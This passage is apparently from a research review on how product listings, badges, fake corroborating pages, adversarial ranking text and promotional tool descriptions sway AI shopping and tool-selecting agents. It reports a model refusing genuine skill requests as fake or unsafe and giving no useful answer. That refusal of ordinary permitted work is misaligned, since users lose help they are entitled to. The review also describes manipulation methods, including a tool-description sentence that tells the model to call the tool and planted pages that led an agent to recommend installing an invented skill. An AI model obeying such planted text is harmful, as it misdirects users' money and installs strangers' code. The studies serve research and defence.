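| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% |

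The problem persists in newer models. Their ranking within this benchmark also changes with the type of claim. Claude Opus 4.8 is second best of the six against bare claims but second worst against claims with added evidence. However, each figure seems to come from only about 60 answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

Bi and colleagues call the danger of well-supported falsehoods the "corroboration trap". SearchGEO found something similar when sources agreed. The agents Bi and colleagues tested could have checked the added evidence but almost never did. When agents with ordinary instructions saw a fake brand, they searched for independent information about it and found a new, genuine page in only about 2% of runs.

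When Bi and colleagues compared two of the models with versions that received a fixed set of pages, as in FORGE, the searching versions still endorsed fewer fake brands. FORGE's rates may therefore be somewhat high for agents that can search for more pages.

Reasoning also helped, contrary to FORGE's finding. It lowered the rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. Both models are newer than the two FORGE tested, and they could use their reasoning to decide what to search for next. This may explain the difference, but nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same models.

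A model's caution can become a weakness. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rank seven options, such as beauty products. One listing included the true claim that its item did not contain a substance, which the researchers had made up. They then supplied a false search result that linked the substance to serious harm. An agent that believed this result would rank the other six items lower, although they did not contain the substance either.

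The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable on most types of listing, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly resisted. The Claude models were also quick to look up the unfamiliar word, which would lead them to the planted pages. The researchers simulated the search result, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real search would return such a page.

Claude did much better in a simpler test. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping runs with nine models. Only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal. It may have done better because the fakes were obvious, since Claude Opus 4.8 often accepted the better-supported claims in Bi and colleagues' test.

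Agents may be better at detecting planted evidence than their recommendations suggest. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on fraudulent websites. When the researchers explicitly asked for an assessment, every model pointed to a fake trust signal, such as invented reviews, on nearly all the scam sites. Shoppers who ask for a good password manager don't normally ask for that assessment. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated in 70% of its runs that it was in a test, so it may behave differently with real shoppers.

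## How listings sway shopping agents

Most sellers have a real product and want an agent to pick it over similar ones on a store's results page. In experiments, the wording, badges and order of listings all change what agents buy, and a badge can outweigh a large difference in price.

### A mock store with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock store called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Its results page showed eight products in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including office lamps, toothpaste and washing machines. An agent received a screenshot of the page and a request to choose a good product for a typical person, with no other requirements. The store had no product pages, so the agent had to decide from the results page alone.

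For each category, the team generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews in each. They also put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four listings, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others, and a notice such as "Only 3 Remaining" on another. They chose the product that got the badge at random. Real stores tend to give badges to products that already sell well, which makes it hard to tell what the badge itself does.

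Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the shopping. The team left out extended reasoning, partly because it is slow.

### What a badge is worth

To separate the effects, the team fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices among several options. It gives each listing a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$V_{ij} = \boldsymbol{\beta}_{\text{pos}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{ij} + \sum_{t}\beta_t\,\text{tag}_{ijt} + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_r\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

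$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

Here *V<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of product *j* on page *i*, and *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that the agent picks it. The vector **x** records the listing's row and column, and each tag variable is 1 if the listing has that tag and 0 otherwise. The term *θ<sub>j</sub>* covers whatever else makes a product attractive, such as its brand. The *β* coefficients, which the team estimated from the agents' choices, measure how much each feature affects the score.

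For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient of "Overall Pick" is 1.060. Suppose the agent picks a certain lamp 10% of the time, so its odds are 0.10/0.90. The badge adds 1.060 to the lamp's score, which multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>1.060</sup>, or 2.89:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times e^{1.060} = 0.321, \qquad \frac{0.321}{1 + 0.321} = 24.3\%$$

The badge therefore raises the lamp's selection share from 10% to 24.3%. The same badge brings it to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

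The model can also convert the badge into money. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the logarithm of price is −1.623. If the store multiplies the lamp's price by *λ*, the higher price cancels the badge when

$$1.060 - 1.623 \ln \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda = e^{1.060/1.623} \approx 1.92$$

So a $30 lamp that gains the badge could cost nearly $58 and keep its 10% share. The same calculation gives a price for the other features:

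| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| "Only X Remaining" notice | −5% | −6% | −15% |

A positive number is the price increase that a feature offsets, and a negative number is the price cut needed to offset the feature. The largest figures are partly extrapolated, because fewer than 2% of the experiment's random price changes were increases of 92% or more. The "Only X Remaining" notice has a statistically significant effect only for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

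The store awards the "Overall Pick" badge, so a seller cannot add it to a listing. The result therefore shows more about the power of stores than of sellers, since stores could direct a lot of agents' spending with a few badges.

The "Sponsored" tag lowers a product's share from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9% compared with an untagged listing in the same position. However, sellers usually buy ads to get a better position. Combining the tag and position coefficients gives a rough estimate of the net effect. An ad that moves a lamp from the bottom row to the top row would raise its share from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, but only to about 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

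### Every model has its own best spot

The three models favored the top row but different columns. If all eight products were identical, the estimated coefficients would imply these selection shares:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
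| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

An even split would give each position 12.5% of an agent's choices. The top left corner, where a store would normally put its first result, gets three times that share from GPT-4.1 but slightly less than 12.5% from Claude Sonnet 4. A seller who pays for first place may therefore get very different value depending on which agents visit the store.

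Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment without a web page, giving the agents a plain text list of product data. This is closer to the data feeds that merchants send to AI companies. Position still mattered, so the bias doesn't come only from how models read screenshots. With Claude Sonnet 4, being first instead of last multiplied a product's odds by about 7.5. (Telling the agents to ignore position helped only partly.)

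The badge had a larger effect in the plain list than on the web page. By the same calculation, "Overall Pick" would raise a product's share with Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 58%, compared with 24% on the web page. The "Sponsored" tag would cut a 10% share with GPT-4.1 to less than 2%.

These effects depend on how much the agents knew about the shopper. When the instructions also said that the user was price-sensitive and that position should not count, the badge raised a listing's share of Claude Sonnet 4's picks from 10% to only about 14%. Badges may well have less effect on an agent that knows its user's budget than they had on the agents in the main experiment.

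### Missed bargains

Disagreement about which toothpaste is best for a typical person is reasonable. To find clear mistakes, the team also made pages where all eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent that chose at random would miss the better item 87.5% of the time. These are the shares of trials in which five of the seven models missed it:

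| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | One item rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models did much better on price, and missing a 1% discount on a $30 lamp costs the user only 30 cents. Mistakes on ratings are more concerning because Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the better-rated item in more than a quarter of trials.

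The agents' written explanations show several errors. Some agents thought all the products were the same. Others noticed the better offer but chose a different one without giving a reason. A few dismissed the better offer as a display error or said they preferred the "standard" price. A 1% price cut meant to win over agents may therefore be wasted.

All the models did well when the user asked for something specific, but they were less reliable at noticing an advantage they hadn't been told to look for. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes when asked to stay within a budget or find a particular color or brand. Claude Sonnet 4's only mistakes were in choosing a color, which it got wrong in 3.8% of trials.

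### When a model update changes what sells

Different models also favored different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire for 45% of fitness-watch purchases, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Some staplers got no sales. If many shoppers let the same model buy for them, a few products could take most of a market even though people's tastes vary.

Those shares can change suddenly. While the team was writing the paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When the team tested the new version on the same catalog, one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share and a Kenmore washing machine lost nearly 26. The best-selling office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory. The preview version had slightly favored products in the bottom row, but the release clearly favored those in the top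 row.

A seller's sales could collapse after such an update even if the seller changed nothing, and the seller may not know that the model is different. Some models are more stable. When the team repeated the main experiment about two months later, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost as before, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row more strongly.

### One rewritten title

Allouah and colleagues tested what a seller could gain from wording alone. They randomly chose one product in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title. They gave the model the results page, the product's features and every competitor's sales, and told it to use only the supplied features and not to make anything up. They then ran the same 200 shuffled pages with the old title and the new one.

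The average gain was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. These averages hide very uneven results. In three quarters of the 24 combinations of category and model, the new title made no statistically significant difference. In the rest it made a large one:

- With Claude Sonnet 4, an iPhone cover gained 9.0 points and a brand of toilet paper gained 15.4.
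- With GPT-4.1, a mousepad gained 21.8 points and an office lamp gained 16.3.
- With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an iPhone cover gained 23.6 points and a brand of toothpaste gained 9.0.

The mousepad's old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned later that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new title put the material, "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front. Most of this change is clearer true information, the most innocent of the five kinds of persuasion. But GPT-4.1 also added the word "Large" to its final recommendation, after having written that a size callout would appeal to buyers "if true". Although a pad of 23.6 by 13.7 inches is arguably large, this shows how a rewrite can add a new claim despite instructions not to invent any.

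The same title gained only 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Gemini gain could be due to chance. GPT-4.1, which wrote the title, also responded to it most strongly. It may have written the kind of title it tends to choose, but one product is too little evidence to tell. The mousepad itself didn't change, and it gained at the expense of competitors such as Amazon Basics and SteelSeries, whose products hadn't become any worse.

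### The price of a sentence

A seller can also add a claim, such as "best-selling". Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such sentences are worth to the seller. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time:

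$$\text{price-equivalent} = \min\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

Here *g* is the extra price as a percentage, and *S*(*g*) is the product's selection share at that price. To cancel out position bias, each product appeared equally often in first and second place. These are the results for GPT-4o with headphones:

| Sentence in the listing | Extra price it offsets |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
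| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it," when the rival's listing says "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% |

The 12.9% premium is worth about $17 on $130 headphones. The last row is the strangest because both listings state the same fact.

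When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the headphones with "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials and the ones with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" in only 72%. But it stopped choosing the headphones with the stock warning as soon as their price rose slightly, while the claim about buyers could offset a real difference in price. Comparing the sentences only at equal prices, which is the usual test, would have been misleading here.

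How much GPT-4o valued an endorsement depended on whether it suited the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth almost nothing on a coffee machine, while a suitable endorsement was worth about as much as one had been for headphones. But the agent had no way to check whether the endorsements were real. The researchers treated them all as true, and a seller who made them up would presumably have earned the same premium.

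The values differ a lot between models. The claim about 10,000 customers was worth 13.4% with Llama 3.3 70B but only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet also chose the product with the low-stock notice in just 19% of equal-price trials. The values vary by product too, with the 10,000-customer claim ranging from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones.

Buecheler and colleagues found that first place could offset a price difference of at most 3.2% on price-sensitive models, much less than in ACES, where a better row could offset a doubling of the price. The gap probably comes mostly from the products. GPT-4o chose the pricier of two otherwise identical pairs of headphones in only 1% of trials when it cost 10% more. In ACES, the products differed in many ways, and a 10% price rise cut a product's odds of being chosen by only about 14% with Claude Sonnet 4. A claim or a good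 position can therefore cost the user more money when the options are hard to compare.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, by Cherep and colleagues, supports the general finding in a more realistic web store. When they varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges, the agents' choices shifted substantially and predictably. The researchers point out that the agents were strongly biased despite not sharing the limits on human thinking that partly explain people's biases.

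### Text built to win a ranking

Other researchers have tried to find the wording that ranks a product as high as possible. In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju published a method that adds a string of tokens to a product's description. A program uses the model's weights to work out which tokens would raise the product's rank. The method requires access to those weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't publish for their main models.

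*Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* describes CORE, a 2026 method that needs no such access. CORE adds one of three kinds of text to what the search engine returns: a short string, an argument comparing the product with its rivals, or something that resembles a review. On average, it moved the target product to first place 80.3% of the time and into the top five 91.4% of the time. The tests used Amazon's top ten results and four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

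The first-place rate is more informative than the top-five rate, because half of any list of ten is already in the top five. Even so, CORE changes content only after the search engine has retrieved it, and Yin and colleagues found that searches often fail to retrieve altered listings. A commercial GEO platform, TopCited.AI, also grew out of research by the lab behind CORE. If no customer wrote the review-like text, a seller who used it would be giving shopping agents fake evidence.

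Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 older methods under the same conditions. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the 2023 set of queries with nearly the same name.) They gave models lists of up to ten items, altered one description at a time, and measured how far the item moved:

$$\text{rank gain} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L - 1}$$

Here *r* is the item's rank and *L* is the length of the list. A lamp that moves from sixth to fourth in a list of ten has a gain of 2/9, or 0.22. A move from last to first has a gain of 1.

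They also asked an AI judge whether each description contained text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set the judge's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. These are some of the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the ranking model:

| Method | Average rank gain | Items moved to first place | Edits that the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
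| Kumar and Lakkaraju's computed strings | 0.013 | 0% | 100% |
| StealthRank, a later method of the same type | 0.031 | 10% | 100% |
| A persuasive passage that an AI writes in one attempt | 0.053 | 7% | 15% |
| Rewrite in a more authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% |
| Rewrite that combines several styles | 0.125 | 22% | 31% |
| AI-written text that the ranking model has tested (Llama as writer) | 0.179 | 24% | 60% |
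| The same with a larger model (Qwen) as writer | 0.177 | 22% | 22% |

The strongest method moved an item up only about 1.6 places in a list of ten. The computed strings hardly worked, although their designers had the ranking model's weights. The designers had optimized the strings with a different prompt, and the effect mostly disappeared when the prompt changed. Yin and colleagues also found that such strings almost never reached an agent's recommendations. The result for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method comes from only 30 items, but the two later methods of the same type did poorly on much larger samples.

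A seller who can keep testing new wording on the target system has a clear advantage. The same model wrote the one-attempt passage and the first version of the tested text, and testing more than tripled the gain. Anyone can test a listing by asking a public chatbot for recommendations and adjusting the wording in response, though the chatbot's varying answers would make the results noisier.

The stronger edits are also harder to recognize, because a good rewrite reads like ordinary product copy, with phrases such as "outshines the competition", while a computed string looks like gibberish. The judge usually gave altered texts higher suspicion scores than the originals, but a working filter needs a cutoff. At the cutoff Nimase and colleagues chose, the authoritative rewrite kept 0.078 of its 0.083 gain. Such a rewrite may be hard to filter partly because it is barely manipulation.

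Results from different studies are hard to compare. Nimase and colleagues scored the same StealthRank texts with that method's own evaluation script and then with theirs. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, although the model was also the same. CORE's 80% success rate therefore doesn't establish that it is more than three times as effective as the best method in the table. GPT-4o-mini was also harder to influence than Llama, and no method gained more than 0.099 with it.

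### Newer models and longer reasoning

The ACES team later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the results in a poster also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. As before, a store's endorsement raised a product's share, the "Sponsored" tag lowered it, position effects varied by model, and AI-written descriptions could bring large gains. The poster's text doesn't quantify these effects, so it doesn't show whether they have become stronger or weaker. The models are also older than some that Bi and colleagues tested in September 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

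Findings on position bias have changed the most. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did. They were less likely to open listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller than for people. Unlike people, they were least likely to open listings in the middle.

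Once an agent had looked at the products, a product's position mattered mainly when the model was set to low reasoning effort. The ACES experiments ran without extended reasoning, so the large position effects they found may not apply to an agent that reasons for longer, though they could still apply to cheap, fast agents. Shoppers may not know which kind they are using.

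## How tool descriptions sway an agent's choice of tool

A shopping agent can compare prices, ratings and reviews, only some of which the merchant controls. An agent choosing between two expense tools usually has only the definitions their providers wrote. It can't see the tools' code, so it has little way to check a description before calling the tool.

In experiments, the wording of a tool's description has a large effect on whether an agent chooses it. Most of these experiments compare tools that do the same job, though, so the agent has little else to base its choice on.

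### One sentence between identical tools

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each with the one tool needed to answer it. They added a copy of that tool and edited only the copy's description. They ran each pair in both orders and counted how often the model called each tool with correct inputs. A model could call both tools or neither, so the two rates don't add up to 100%.

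The most effective single edit added one sentence, which claimed that the tool was the most effective one for its purpose and told the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. These are the ratios for some of the edits:

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective, plus the instruction | 7.5 | 7.8 |
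| Claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All of these combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The first edit mixes praise with an instruction to the model, so it is partly prompt injection. When Faghih and colleagues tested the two parts separately on GPT-4.1, the praise alone gave a ratio of 4.4 to 1 and the instruction alone gave 3.0 to 1. A filter that removed only the instruction would therefore leave much of the effect in place.

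Across ten models, the tool with the added sentence was used correctly in an average of 81.8% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the original. The effect was stronger than average in the reasoning model o4-mini, which used the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and never used the original.

The edited description barely affected the accuracy of users' answers because the tools were identical. GPT-4.1 answered 78.9% of the requests correctly with the edited description and 81.0% when both tools had the same one. The experiment measures how easily a provider can take traffic from an equally good competitor.

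### Praise that carries no information

Active maintenance is a real advantage if the claim is true, so a model that responds to the claim is not necessarily making a mistake. Wang tested praise that contains no information about the tool. Wang showed an agent two listings with the same functional text, one with added praise, and required it to call exactly one tool. A script checked that no praise phrase contained numbers, units or words about capabilities. The agents were GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and every trial was run with the listings in both orders.

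Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main trials, a practice called preregistration, though in the project's own repository instead of an outside registry. The first 11 kinds of tool gave these results:

| Kind of praise | Example | Gain with nano (points) | Gain with mini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | 31 | 39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | 18 | 16 |
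| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | 7 | 24 |
| Outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | 6 | 4 |
| All four together | | 44 | 43 |

Combining all four kinds raised the praised tool's selection share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. The smallest gains in the table could be due to chance.

In an earlier exploratory test on four models, adding false claims to a tool's description did not measurably increase its share. Wang compared descriptions that only praised a tool with descriptions that also contained invented statistics and endorsements. With the invented claims, the tool's share fell by 2 points, which is within chance. Three of the four models already chose the praised tool almost every time, so there was little room for a gain. A provider who wants traffic from such models may have no reason to risk a false claim.

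List order mattered even more than praise. When the two listings were identical, the agent picked the first tool about 86% of the time, a lead of about 72 percentage points over the second. Faghih and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4.1, which used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. But in Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second tool 79% of the time.

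Praise can make up for a bad position. With nano, a praised tool listed second got 98% of the picks, compared with 76% for an unpraised tool listed first. With mini, the two were picked about equally often.

### Wrong country or wrong size

Choosing the praised tool hurts the user when that tool can't do the job. Wang tested this by giving the praised tool a limit that ruled it out. In some pairs the limit was a category, such as a region or a language. For example, a user wanted the weather in Nairobi, but the praised tool covered only the United States. In others the limit was a number, as when a user wanted to email 120 people but the praised tool could send to only three at a time.

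Praise never led either model to a tool with the wrong coverage. When the limit was a number, it raised nano's picks of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The failures with nano were concentrated in a few kinds of task:

| What the task needed | Limits of the two tools | Nano picked the inadequate tool, without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB or 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
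| Find 15 sources | 5 or 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds or 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 or 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 or 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |
| Analyze 250,000 rows | 1,000 or 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |
| Cover a region or language (8 kinds of tool) | Wrong or right coverage | 0% | 0% |

(The overall rise from 16% to 51% leaves out code and data analysis, which belonged to a separate set that Wang held back until the analysis was final.)

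"United States only" directly conflicts with "Nairobi". To reject the 5 MB tool, a model has to identify file size as relevant, find both limits and compare megabytes with gigabytes. Wang suggests that cases are hard when the units differ or the shortfall is small. This fits most of the table, but it fits the invitations less well, because their units match and the gap is wide. The explanation is still a guess, since there are only six numeric tasks.

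Promotion may also lead some models to pick a tool with the wrong coverage. In the exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the promoted tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials, though three other setups with DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini also never picked a tool with the wrong coverage. The sales text in those tests was longer and looser than the praise in the main study.

Praise added at most about three points to how often a tool was chosen if it demanded unnecessary access to personal data. However, the user's requests in those cases stated that the task needed no personal data, whereas the email request never mentioned that recipient limits mattered. A model may be much better at applying a requirement that the user has stated.

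Several other things limit the study:

- The preregistered part covers two small models, and mini saw praise on only three of the first 11 kinds of tool.
- Wang decided to separate categories from numbers after seeing the data. The preregistered test pooled them, and on the first 11 kinds of tool it met its own standard of support for mini but not for nano.
- Independent raters had not yet finished checking whether any praise phrase makes a checkable claim, so the results are provisional. An analysis that kept every phrase gave the same verdicts.
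- On the three kinds of tool that Wang held back, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 points with nano and 31 with mini, but no single kind had a clear effect.

Real registries offer more than two tools. In an exploratory test with five, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini always picked the tool with sales language in its description, regardless of its position in the list. Claude picked it 47% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

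Wang also tested structured fields, "Sponsored" labels and warnings as remedies.

### Favorites without a sales pitch

Agents favor some tools over others even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five real tools from a commercial marketplace. The tools in each group did the same job, such as translating text or looking up an address. The researchers gave seven models 100 requests per group and ran each request five times, so that every tool was listed first once.

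They measured favoritism as the distance from an even split:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Here *K* is the number of tools and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the selection share of tool *i*. If one of five tools gets 60% of the picks and the others get 10% each, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4. This means 40% of the picks would have to move to other tools to make the split even.

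The models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The same formula applied to list positions gave values from 0.17 to 0.50. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the weakest preference among tools and the strongest among positions. The researchers saw a similar pattern in the tool groups, where models relied more on list order when no tool stood out.

Most of the models also favored the same tools, which sends most of the traffic to the same few providers. If the models' preferences differed, they might offset one another across a market.

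The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording had little consistent effect, which seems to contradict the two experiments above. The results probably differ because Faghih and colleagues and Wang added praise to one of two otherwise matching descriptions, while Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 real descriptions that differed in many ways. Praise may decide between close substitutes and matter less when one description fits the request better. Even with all seven features that Blankenstein's team tested, a simple model explained less than 40% of the variation in the tools' shares.

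When researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, agents' choices shifted substantially, though the effect varied a lot between groups. Changing the tools' names had a smaller and less predictable effect.

Training can also make a model favor a tool. The researchers further trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool. The tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and reached only 12.8% by the end. A provider can't normally add that much text to a model's training set, but a company that publishes a lot of documentation may get a similar but smaller benefit.

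### Automated rewriting and a stock paragraph

A provider can also have a language model write and revise a tool's name and description, much as companies already improve advertisements. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assumed an ordinary provider who can edit its tool's name and description, read competitors' listings and see how often agents pick each tool. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a new name and description, the researchers measured how often agents picked the tool over 100 requests, and the model used the result to write the next version.

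They compared this with a fixed paragraph of praise, adapted from Faghih and colleagues, which they added unchanged to every tool's description:

| Model choosing the tool | No change | Automated rewriting | Fixed paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 76% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 61% |
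| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 38% |

The headline figure of 81% is for DeepSeek. On the other five models, the fixed paragraph did better than automated rewriting, even though the rewriting figures come from each tool's best round. Copying a stock paragraph may therefore help a provider more than paying for repeated testing. For product listings, by contrast, Nimase and colleagues found that repeated testing more than tripled the gain.

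Automated rewriting might still be worth the effort if registries start filtering sales language. Sneh and colleagues prompted their model to keep the text realistic and express the bias through factual-sounding claims, which makes the result harder to recognize than a stock paragraph.

### Accurate descriptions win picks too

Many real tool descriptions are so poor that a provider can gain a great deal by fixing them. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with the underlying code across 10,831 MCP servers. About 73% of the servers had tool names that others also used. In 3,449 cases the description gave the wrong meaning for an input, in 3,093 it left out what the tool returns, and in 572 it described something the code doesn't do.

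The researchers then took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing files or calendars. In each group they rewrote only one server's description, making it accurate, complete and clear about when to use the tool. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that a familiar name couldn't affect the choice, and sent 100 requests to each group.

GPT-4o-mini picked the improved server 72% of the time, whereas an even split would have given it 20%. The study's 260% increase is relative to that 20%. The share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. It was higher for vague requests (78%) than for detailed ones (68%), presumably because a vague request gives the model less information to base its choice on.

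In a separate test, the researchers varied one quality at a time. These are the differences in selection share between descriptions that did well and badly on each:

- a clear account of what the tool does and when to use it, 11.6 points;
- accuracy, 8.8 points;
- completeness, 5.9 points;
- conciseness, 1.5 points.

The 72% result shows that a provider can get its tool chosen more often by informing the agent. That share is similar to the best results for automated rewriting and stock praise, although the models and tools differed. Better descriptions also help after the agent chooses a tool, because an agent that knows what an input means is less likely to call the tool incorrectly.

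The result for accuracy is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-4o-mini had no access to the code and couldn't have known which descriptions were accurate. It probably responded to features that accurate descriptions tend to have, such as specific details that match the request. A precise but false description might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. They also used only one small model and assumed that the improved server would otherwise have had a 20% share. Blankenstein and colleagues' findings suggest that real shares are rarely so even.

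Providers can also misuse the advice to explain when an agent should use a tool. For an expense tool, "use this to record a business expense" is helpful. A provider could broaden it to "use this for any request that mentions money," and it would still look like documentation.

### Skills that an agent installs

Some agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for particular kinds of tasks. A bad skill recommendation is riskier than a bad product recommendation because it can put a stranger's instructions and code on the user's computer. Chen and colleagues extended SearchGEO to test this with agents that learned about skills from web search.

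Researchers began with ten tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and planted three apparently unconnected sources that recommended an invented skill. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill in all ten cases and gave the user the exact command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten.

However, Claude was almost as negative when the search results were genuine. It rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. Claude's perfect record against invented skills is therefore weak evidence that it can tell real skills from fake ones.

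The stakes of the task seem to have affected whether Claude rejected OpenClaw. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the agent would only read information, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

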